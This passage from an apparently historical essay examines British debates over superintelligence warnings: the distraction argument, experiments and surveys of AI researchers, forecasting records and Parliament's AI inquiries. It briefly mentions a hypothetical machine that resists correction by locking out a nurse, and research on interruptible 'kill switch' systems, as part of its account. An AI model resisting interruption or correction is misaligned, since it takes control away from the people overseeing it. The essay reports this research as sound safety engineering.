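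Boden, by contrast, thought fear of the singularity had been useful, although she considered the singularity itself an illusion. In the summary of her 2015 Cambridge lecture, she listed unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots, some of them military, as good reasons to worry about AI. She wrote that fear of the singularity had had "the good effect of waking up the AI community" to these dangers, and that people were taking them seriously at last. She had just taken part in a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, so she had some first-hand knowledge of this. Her account is also useful because she had no wish to promote the idea of the singularity, but she could not know what her colleagues would have done without the fear of it.

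Häggström explains how Winfield and Boden could each be right under different conditions. Suppose that the world gives 100 units of attention to the dangers of AI, 10 of them to superintelligence and 90 to present harms. If superintelligence then gets 30 and the total stays at 100, present harms fall to 70, as the distraction argument predicts. But if the publicity raises the total to 150, present harms get 120. In general,

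change for present harms = change in the total − change for superintelligence.

Present harms therefore get less attention only if total attention grows by less than attention to superintelligence does. Winfield and Sharkey assumed the total would grow by less, and Boden thought she had seen it grow by more, but neither side had measured it.

### What happens when people read about extinction?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

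They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

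If talk of superintelligence distracts from immediate harms, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about those harms than people who have read nothing. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings of immediate harms, which should be negative if the distraction argument is right.

| Question about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
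|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How great would their impact be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for testing so many, since three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the +0.18 difference was clearly significant. The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people in every group still thought immediate harms more likely.

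The −0.42 result deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Hoes and Gilardi's larger third experiment did not reproduce it, which is a good reason to suspect a fluke. But only the second experiment had British participants, so the third could not have detected an effect that was present in Britain and absent in America.

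A more basic limitation is that participants could rate both bias and extinction highly, while a minister has to divide limited time between them. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they read a few headlines once. Years of news coverage might affect them differently. In 2024 most of them had probably already heard about biased or unreliable AI, which was less true of Winfield's readers ten years earlier.

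The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces people's other worries about AI. They are much weaker evidence about how governments and research funders divide their time and money, which is what Sharkey most needed to change.

Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public involvement in AI policy, concluded that campaigns about existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". They found that people were more concerned when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of superintelligence could not have drawn much public attention away from other issues.

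### Did the money and the campaigning go elsewhere?

Häggström describes two studies from 2023. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about the dangers of advanced AI gave more support to work on its present harms. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources after that spring's publicity about extinction, and present harms seemed to be receiving substantially more of both by the end of the year. But ChatGPT had come out a few months before the publicity and would probably have increased interest in every aspect of AI anyway. Häggström calls the evidence preliminary and says only that critics should be less certain that publicity for one set of problems hurts the other.

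Some of the money for work on superintelligence was clearly new, including Musk's funding for Bostrom, which the BBC's *How safe can artificial intelligence be?* also mentioned. Musk is very unlikely to have spent it on work on biased airport software instead. Researchers' time is more likely to be fixed, at least over a few years, because a student who writes a thesis on superintelligence does not write one on care robots.

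Sharkey's campaign is a useful test of whether talk of superintelligence distracted from other dangers, because it began before the warnings of 2014 and continued alongside them. Hawking and his co-authors named autonomous weapons among the near-term dangers in their 2014 article. In July 2015 Hawking, Musk and Stuart Russell signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark had co-founded to study existential risks, organised the letter. The publicity about superintelligence thus brought Sharkey's cause some famous supporters. Treaty talks stalled because governments that wanted these weapons could block an agreement, and there is no sign that concern about superintelligence distracted the diplomats.

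Winfield's version of the argument, about climate change and bioterrorism, is harder to test. Governments reached the Paris climate agreement in December 2015, when the publicity about Hawking was still recent, so the distraction cannot have been overwhelming, but nobody can say whether they would have done more without it.

Whether distraction did any harm depends, as Häggström points out, on whether the danger from superintelligence is real. Attention to an imaginary danger is wasted, but a real one may justify taking some attention away from other problems. Even with good evidence of distraction, critics would therefore still have to show that the danger is remote or imaginary, and for that they need the arguments about human-level AI and self-improvement.

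Tony Cohn, a professor at Leeds, was concerned about both present harms and future systems. He told AFP in 2014 that full AI would not arrive in his lifetime, and in 2023 he still thought AGI was not imminent. He told the Science Media Centre that the real concern "today" was fake news, and that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems "is certainly now".

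## Were the cosmologists and philosophers speaking outside their expertise?

Stephen Hawking was a physicist and Nick Bostrom is a philosopher, and neither built AI systems. Some AI researchers thought this was reason enough to discount their warnings. If they were right, there is no need to work through Bostrom's argument step by step.

### Who made the charge?

Joanna Bryson openly questioned Hawking's and Bostrom's expertise in AI in January 2017, when a Reddit user asked what she thought of Hawking's remark to the BBC. Bryson (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, replied that Hawking had said nothing that Bostrom hadn't already said, "which makes sense since he doesn't do AI", and added, "Though neither does Bostrom."

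Yorick Wilks took the complaint further in his Gresham College lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (May 2019). He advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knows anything about the technology, and possibly whether the author has hands-on experience of it.

The bluntest versions of this objection came from outside Britain. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, told an interviewer in 2017 that Hawking and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, had one thing in common: "they don't work in AI themselves". The blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reproduces the exchange. The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* (2017) quotes Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, who wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, "who possess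 no formal training in the field". Winikoff, a professor at the University of Otago in New Zealand, objected when a newspaper called the physicist Max Tegmark an AI expert.

Calo's version of this objection is the weakest because he is a professor of law. If only people with formal training in AI may judge its dangers, he is no more entitled to do so than Hawking was. He was also not quite fair to Bostrom, who had studied computational neuroscience as well as philosophy.

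Most of the British critics who responded to Hawking's warning in December 2014 did not argue that he was speaking outside his expertise. Bishop began his *New Scientist* article by remarking that one is not often "obliged to proclaim a much-loved genius wrong", but this was a comment on Hawking's fame, and he went on to give reasons for disagreeing. Dennis, in *Viewpoint*, a statement from the University of Liverpool, said that nobody was close to producing the general AI Hawking was talking about. Reid, in *Expert Comment*, a piece for Liverpool Hope University, joked that Hawking had taken time out from the gravitational singularity to comment on the technological one.

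Journalists and press offices did more than the researchers to present the dispute as experts against an outsider. The Independent contrasted Hawking's "apocalyptic vision" with the views of Bishop, whom it called "one expert in artificial intelligence". Two days after the BBC interview, the science writer Mike McRae accused Hawking of "expert-creep" in Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014), by which he meant famous scientists making public statements outside their own field. However, people on either side could be called experts. The University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, a feature on whether robots would take over the world, included Rees among its experts.

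McRae made a better point when a reader objected that Hawking had a right to speak and that AI experts should simply answer him. McRae replied that Hawking was a celebrity, and the average AI expert would struggle to get the same attention for a correction. This is a fair complaint about publicity, but it gives no reason to think Hawking was wrong.

### Wilks on Bostrom and science fiction

Wilks did not think philosophers should keep quiet about AI. He said that Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett had questioned its methods and done the subject "a great deal of good". But he objected that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without diagnosing its methods and successes in detail. Wilks added that Joseph Weizenbaum had "at least" built ELIZA, the conversational program he warned people about in 1976.

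Without that knowledge, Wilks thought, Bostrom was no better a prophet than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne, who were sometimes right and often wrong. He saw the influence of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, in Bostrom's picture of a single machine that is good at everything and has a fixed final goal unknown to the people around it. But an idea can appear in a film and still be true. Wilks's own lecture began with Alan Turing, who had helped to design some of the first computers and had warned in a 1951 radio talk, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do."

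Wilks's technical knowledge was most useful in assessing IBM's Watson. Bostrom had imagined extending such a system until it contained the whole Library of Congress, and thought it would then know far more than any person and be at least weakly superintelligent. But Watson relied on shallow techniques from the 1990s, refined over a decade, and Wilks thought it won *Jeopardy!* largely because it could press the button faster than people can. It had no representation of what its texts meant, so a larger library would not have made it intelligent.

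Wilks was right about Watson, but Watson turned out to be a poor guide to the next kind of machine. Language models later gained much of their ability by training on enormous quantities of text, and Bostrom's idea that a machine could become far more capable by absorbing a library looks more plausible now than it did in 2019.

Other parts of the lecture are philosophy, where Wilks had no professional advantage over Bostrom. He asked why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed when people change theirs. Bostrom's answer was that a machine judges any change by its current goals, and by that standard a change usually looks like a loss. Wilks also suggested that a superintelligence might revere humanity, as people in most religions have worshipped their creator. He did not explain where this reverence would come from, although he complained that Bostrom never explained the source of a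 machine's hostile values, which Bostrom's argument did not require.

### What do people who build AI know?

The remarks about credentials have a serious argument behind them. People who build AI see it fail, so they should be better than outsiders at judging how far one impressive result is from a general ability. A robot's engineers remember the months when it fell over, which the public doesn't see in a successful demonstration. Brooks said that people who work in AI "know how hard it is to get anything to actually work", especially in a product.

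Like Bundy, Brooks thought outsiders had read too much into AlphaGo's victories. He had recently visited DeepMind, where the researchers admitted that things could easily have gone very wrong.

Bundy gave a historical example of computer scientists understanding the limits of computers better than a famous physicist. In 1983 President Reagan, with the support of the physicist Edward Teller, proposed a system of satellites and lasers to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have checked its decisions. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started the war the system was meant to prevent. He and some Edinburgh colleagues met scientists from the Ministry of Defence, who admitted that they agreed.

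In that case the computer scientists were judging a machine that somebody proposed to build with known methods. Brooks's interviewer pointed out that Musk was worried about AI's future capabilities, not its current ones. Brooks responded by asking what behaviour a regulation would change today. That is a good question for a legislator, but it has no bearing on what AI will be able to do in thirty years.

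Bostrom's argument also draws on several kinds of knowledge. An AI researcher has an advantage in judging whether current methods could lead to human-level AI. But building robots gives no special authority on whether a machine can have a foolish final goal however intelligent it is, or on how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe. Bryson's "neither does Bostrom" could at most count against the first step of his argument.

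### Did AI researchers disagree with Hawking?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, was an author of the first warning in May 2014 and knew more about AI than his co-authors, so the warning was not only a physicist's opinion. Many readers would not have noticed his involvement. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, for example, opened with "the world's most famous physicist" and mentioned Russell only later.

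Murray Shanahan, whom Imperial College London's press office had called less pessimistic than Hawking, held a position between Hawking's and Boden's. In his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, he treated human-level AI as possible in theory but, like Boden, thought it would be hard to achieve. He shared much of Bostrom's view of what would happen once it existed, including that the step to superintelligence could be very quick. He declined to predict dates and examined a range of scenarios instead.

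Philosophers were divided too. Floridi (2016), writing in the Financial Times as a professor of philosophy at Oxford, said that Musk's fear of a machine that would dominate humanity was mistaken. John Searle also rejected Bostrom's argument. Two of the three arguments in Bishop's reply to Hawking came from Searle and from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on the theory of black holes. Dismissing philosophers and physicists as unqualified would therefore also mean dismissing most of Bishop's case.

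A requirement of formal training in AI would also exclude Boden, who trained in medicine, philosophy and psychology. She became an authority on AI by studying and writing about it for decades, and nobody on either side suggested that she was unqualified. Bostrom had spent less time on the subject, but he learned about it in much the same way.

By 2023 it was even harder to argue that the warnings came from people outside the field, because Geoffrey Hinton had begun to share their concern. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. MIT Sloan reported that he had long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain, and that he now saw AI as a fairly imminent "existential threat". His change of view does not prove that the threat is real.

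### What surveys of AI researchers found

Individual names can support either side, so surveys are better evidence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom surveyed four groups: the 100 most cited AI researchers, members of the Greek AI society, and people at two sets of conferences. They asked each group when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

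Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, first in 2016 and most recently in 2023. Their definition was harder to meet because it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited researchers | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
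| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

In all of these surveys, the typical researcher expected such machines in this century. Boden knew she was in a minority in doubting it. The critics who said only that human-level AI was decades away were in the mainstream, but so was Bostrom, who thought the survey medians were, if anything, too early.

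The researchers also thought disaster was possible. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* reports that the most cited group gave an average probability of 8% to an "existential catastrophe" and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

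Low response rates are a problem, because people who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it. In 2016, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell noted in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of the most cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 replied, but even if the other 71 were all unworried, at least 15 of the most cited researchers saw a substantial danger. That is a minority, but it contradicts the claim that only outsiders were concerned.

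Dafoe and Russell were replying to Oren Etzioni, the head of an AI research institute in Seattle, who had run his own survey. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity.

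Etzioni had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, not whether they considered it a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find himself counted among the unworried. He and Dafoe pointed out that the same figures could support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still disagreed with Russell and Dafoe on many details.

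### Do AI experts forecast better than other people?

A survey shows what experts believe, but they may all be wrong. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly with unique events and slow feedback. An engineer learns within hours whether a program works, but nobody has had practice forecasting the arrival of human-level AI.

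Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used this research to explain why they expected poor forecasts. Of the 257 predictions in their database, which ran from 1950 to 2012, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied enormously, but more than a third fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

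They also reported that experts did no better than non-experts. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had already called the two groups "indistinguishable". This finding was mistaken, though it would have been an excellent reply to Brooks and Bryson if it had been correct.

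Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and the label "expert authority" seems to have meant that the person relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Several people, including Rodney Brooks, were therefore in both the expert and non-expert groups. Bostrom had the label, while some professional AI researchers did not. Sotala (2016), in the same source, accepted the correction and said that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about the data.

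Armstrong then compared predictions by occupation, using an edited version of the data. The table shows how far ahead each group placed human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These figures partly support the critics. Ordinary AI researchers were more cautious than futurists, as Brooks would have expected. But the people trying to build general systems were the most optimistic, and people outside the field were the most sceptical. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the table doesn't show which group was right.

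Public predictions may not represent what most researchers think, since those who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to say so publicly. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Most of them, correctly, did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Two older cases show that credentials are a weak guide to whose predictions about AI will be right. In 1955 four of the best-qualified people in the world proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They thought ten researchers could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and machines that improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well organised, and judged that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast of its day, but it was far too optimistic. Ten years later Dreyfus,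 a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted, largely correctly, that early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties.

In both cases the sceptic did better, which might encourage Boden. But by the critics' own rule, people in 1965 should have ignored Dreyfus. Sceptical experts have also been wrong. Dafoe and Russell recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

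Armstrong and colleagues distinguished between problems that yield to steady work, where progress is fairly predictable, and problems that need a new insight, which nobody can date in advance. Boden and Winfield both thought that human-level AI needed new theories. If they were right, they had good reason to distrust anyone who gave a date, but they could not know that the missing ideas were far off.

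More recent expert forecasts have tended to predict dates that were too late. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do a passable job in late 2022. Grading such forecasts involves judgement. *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the survey's 32 milestones for Asterisk, says it was hard to tell exactly when AI had first achieved something.

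The predicted date for human-level AI in Grace's surveys also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation gave a median year of 2116, which is 69 years later than the median for a very similar question about human-level AI. Researchers who knew how far away human-level AI was would not have revised their estimate so much in one year or given such different answers to similar questions.

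Armstrong and colleagues suggested imagining that a prediction came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, to avoid being swayed by reputation. Hawking's few sentences to the BBC lose most of their force under this test. Bostrom's argument loses much less, since a reader can check its steps without knowing who wrote it. Brooks's assurance that builders know how hard AI is depends heavily on his reputation.

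### The AAAI panel, Puerto Rico and the open letter

AI researchers had begun to discuss these dangers among themselves before Hawking spoke. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, and Boden was a member. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Most of the panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, but they still wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems.

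Six years later, in January 2015, Boden went to the conference in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute organised with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It brought AI researchers together with people who feared superintelligence, including Bostrom and Musk. Her presence at both meetings shows that the two sides were talking, and that the organisers of the second were willing to invite a sceptic.

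An open letter came out of the Puerto Rico meeting. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* summed up the aim as robots that do just what we tell them to. The letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction. A longer accompanying paper on research priorities covered employment, law, security and the control of very capable systems.

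Such a letter was easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that someone shared Hawking's fears. Hawking and Musk signed it, and so did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who has often dismissed fears of superintelligence. But the letter does show that leading AI researchers and the outsiders who had alarmed them could agree on a programme of work within weeks of the BBC interview. According to the first warning, experts were doing too little about the risks. Many experts now said publicly that more research was needed.

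### Who had an interest in calming the public?

Opponents could question the motives of critics who challenged Hawking's credentials. AI researchers depend on grants and public goodwill, and a frightened public might want their work stopped. McRae, who sympathised with them, wrote in Skeptic that they often have to justify their research to the public, sometimes to secure funding. Brooks ran a company that sold robots. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that Brooks's supporters at the 2017 event came from Amazon's and Toyota's robotics businesses.

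British researchers had a particular reason to be wary of grand claims. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, another outsider, reported that AI had achieved far less than its founders had promised, and government funding for it shrank for years. Bundy, who was at Edinburgh at the time, wrote in 2016 that he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect the latest one to deliver what earlier ones had not. A researcher who remembered that period might play down superintelligence to protect the field, or might simply have learned that such promises usually fail.

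The British critics' public statements do not fit well with a wish to calm people. Sharkey campaigned against armed robots, and Bishop told newspaper readers that existing AI might already be an existential threat. Someone trying to protect research grants would hardly have done either. The suspicion of self-interest is more plausible for Brooks and the robotics executives, who had products to sell, though a commercial interest does not make them wrong about how hard robotics is.

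Some of the people warning about superintelligence also had money at stake. *Fear humans, not artificial intelligence*, an essay on the website of the cognitive scientist Bradley Love, describes talk of an existential threat as "a call to be funded generously" and a chance to mix with the technology elite. Bostrom's institute benefited from Musk's donation. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the World Economic Forum article, ran MIRI, which depended on donations from people worried about superintelligence. He also acknowledged that AI scientists are not experts at long-term forecasting, and concluded that people should distrust confident claims in both directions.

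Hinton's case is unusual because his warning went against his own interests. He worked for Google, which had invested heavily in neural networks, and left in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

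## What did Parliament do with the critics' advice?

Two select committees, one in the Commons and one in the Lords, held inquiries into AI between 2016 and 2018. Select committees bring together members of several parties to question witnesses and make recommendations. By convention the government replies, but it does not have to agree. Both committees published their evidence and footnoted their reports, so anyone can check which witnesses they relied on. These records are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether the critics influenced politicians.

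### The Commons inquiry of 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government could not produce one, and in March 2016 the committee launched an inquiry. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. It published its conclusions that October in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

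Superintelligence came up in the first question. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May shows that the chair, Nicola Blackwood, quoted Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and asked Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, what was realistic. Jennings said that narrow AI was already in everyday use, but that the general kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away". Winfield would have given much the same answer. However, Jennings also told the MPs that scientists should start talking to the public about the subject immediately.

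Later in the session, Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked a question close to Bostrom's, which was whether the public had reason to fear "an entity" that people might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, replied that regulation and testing should allay such fears, and mentioned trials in California in which driverless cars had fewer accidents than human drivers. Dowd said he needed a firmer basis than that.

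He got a more informative answer when he asked how anyone could check a system that goes on learning after its release. Jennings said that engineers can prove some things about fixed software if they are willing to pay for the work. He called doing the same for adaptive systems "an area of science that we do not really know how to do". This was awkward for anyone who, like Winfield, wanted AI to be provably safe, because nobody could supply a proof for the systems that most needed one.

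None of the five main critics gave oral evidence, but Nelson told the MPs that the research councils had published principles of robotics, which Boden, Bryson and Winfield had helped to write. Winfield also sent a written submission, from which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted his view that investigators must be able to inspect the logic behind a decision that turns out to be "disastrously wrong". The committee also used his explanation that people trust airlines because the industry is highly regulated, has an excellent safety record and investigates its accidents thoroughly.

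### What the MPs wrote about long-term risk

The committee dealt with human-level AI in a few sentences of its introduction. It used the phrase "specialised tricks" from Boden's 2015 Cambridge lecture to describe what existing AI could do, and cited the lecture again when explaining that translation programs do not understand language as people do. It noted a continuing debate about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive, then quoted the warning by Hawking and his co-authors against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The MPs did not say which side they agreed with.

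The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said that nobody had yet developed general AI, citing the Royal Society and Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Those who warned about superintelligence and their critics agreed on this point, so it could not settle their argument.

In a passage about checking that AI works as intended, the MPs did mention the idea of a machine that resists correction, like the hospital robot that locks out the night nurse. DeepMind and researchers at Oxford, including Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, were working on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. The committee also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then a new paper, whose first author was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. The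 committee presented the kill switch work and the paper as useful engineering research and did not connect either with Hawking's warning.

### A commission like Warnock's

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge sent the MPs a joint submission with the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, when the technique was only a few years old. Her committee proposed a regulator for fertility treatment and a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, and Parliament later made both law. Her inquiry was an attractive precedent for people worried about superintelligence because it had led to limits on research that was still at an early stage.

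The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended something similar, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. It would study what "recent and potential developments in AI" meant for society, ethics and the law. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public. The commission would draw up principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's "progression".

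The risk institutes deserve only part of the credit for this. Jennings had also praised Warnock's inquiry in his evidence. The campaign group Future Advocacy asked for a similar body, and Nesta, an innovation foundation, had proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission" that February.

The MPs thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field. They listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as issues that needed continuing attention, and most of these matched Winfield's concerns. The list did not include superintelligence, although a commission with a remit to study "potential developments" could have taken it up. The MPs therefore supported the kind of body the risk institutes wanted, but mostly for other reasons.

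The committee treated Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in a similar way. He gave oral evidence alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. In their chapter on ethics and law, the MPs quoted Cotton-Barratt on the need for transparent decisions, the privacy of medical data and Britain's lead in research on the implications of AI. They also reported Moyes's demand that a human should always specify the target of an attack, which Sharkey also campaigned for, but they made no recommendation about weapons.

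### Who gave evidence to the Lords?

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions that autumn and received 223 pieces of written evidence. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out on 16 April 2018 and lists all the witnesses in an appendix.

Bostrom was in the first group of witnesses, with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford. Winfield and Sharkey appeared later. The table shows the evidence the two sides gave to each inquiry.

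| Evidence | Critics | Researchers on long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commons, oral | None | Cotton-Barratt |
| Commons, written | Winfield | Cotton-Barratt; Price; the Global Priorities Project; the joint submission from Oxford and Cambridge |
| Lords, oral | Winfield; Sharkey | Bostrom |
| Lords, written | Sharkey; Bundy, jointly with six others | The Future of Humanity Institute; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; Shahar Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others |

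In November 2017 the peers visited the Leverhulme Centre, also in Cambridge, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades. Not everyone there works on superintelligence, so the right-hand column somewhat overstates how often the peers heard about the subject. Even so, the risk researchers submitted more documents than the critics did, and their best-known member spoke first, so the peers had ample access to their arguments.

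Boden, Bryson and Shadbolt do not appear in the list by name, but they may have contributed through organisations. The computer science department at Bath, where Bryson worked, sent a submission, as did the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which Sharkey co-directed. The head of technology at the Open Data Institute, which Shadbolt had co-founded, gave oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee quoted him on why nobody can simply own the data about a telephone call.

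Boden was also an adviser to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence. MPs and peers set up such groups informally to follow subjects that interest them. The groups hold meetings and publish papers, but they are not official committees, and the government does not have to respond to them. Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired the AI group and chaired the Lords inquiry, so Boden had a connection to the person best placed to use her advice, though this does not show that he followed it.

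The peers' call for evidence also gave respondents little reason to discuss superintelligence. It asked how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, and it invited "pragmatic solutions". None of its 11 questions mentioned superintelligence or extinction. Someone who expected human-level AI around 2050, as the most cited researchers in Bostrom's survey did, would have had little to say about it within those limits.

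### What Winfield and Sharkey asked for

Winfield gave evidence on 17 October 2017 with Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of the standards association of the IEEE, a worldwide body for engineers. In that session, Winfield compared AIs to washing machines and asked for engineering standards, transparency and ethical approval.

An engineering standard states what a product must do and how to test it, so a manufacturer can show that its product complies and a court or an inspector can check. Winfield was describing work already in progress, because he was chairing the group drafting an IEEE standard on transparency in autonomous systems. Transparency would help investigators after an accident, as he had told the MPs, while ethical approval comes earlier, when somebody can still change or stop a project.

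All three would be worth having whether or not superintelligence is possible, and people who feared superintelligence could support them too. That made Winfield a useful witness for a committee looking for practical measures.

The published recommendations of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence follow some of his requests more closely than others. The committee wrote that companies must make their systems more intelligible, or regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in significant and sensitive areas of life. It was more cautious about ethical approval. It wanted research funders to require applicants to show awareness of the implications of their work and how others might misuse it, but applicants could do this without changing anything. The committee considered AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and preferred to leave existing regulators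 in charge of their sectors.

Many other witnesses also wanted transparency. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for it in pricing, and others wanted companies to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The similarity between Winfield's evidence and the recommendations therefore only weakly suggests that he persuaded anyone.

Sharkey appeared with Major Kitty McKendrick of the army, Mike Stone, a former head of information technology at the Ministry of Defence, and Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales. The committee had invited Sharkey as an expert on weapons, and its conclusions on that subject were close to his. It said that Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon differed from other countries' and asked the government to change it.

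The British definition covered only machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". A drone that chose and killed its own targets would not count as autonomous unless it also had something like human understanding, so the definition left out the machines that worried Sharkey. The peers also proposed five principles for AI, the last of which was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

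### "Far more mundane, yet still pressing"

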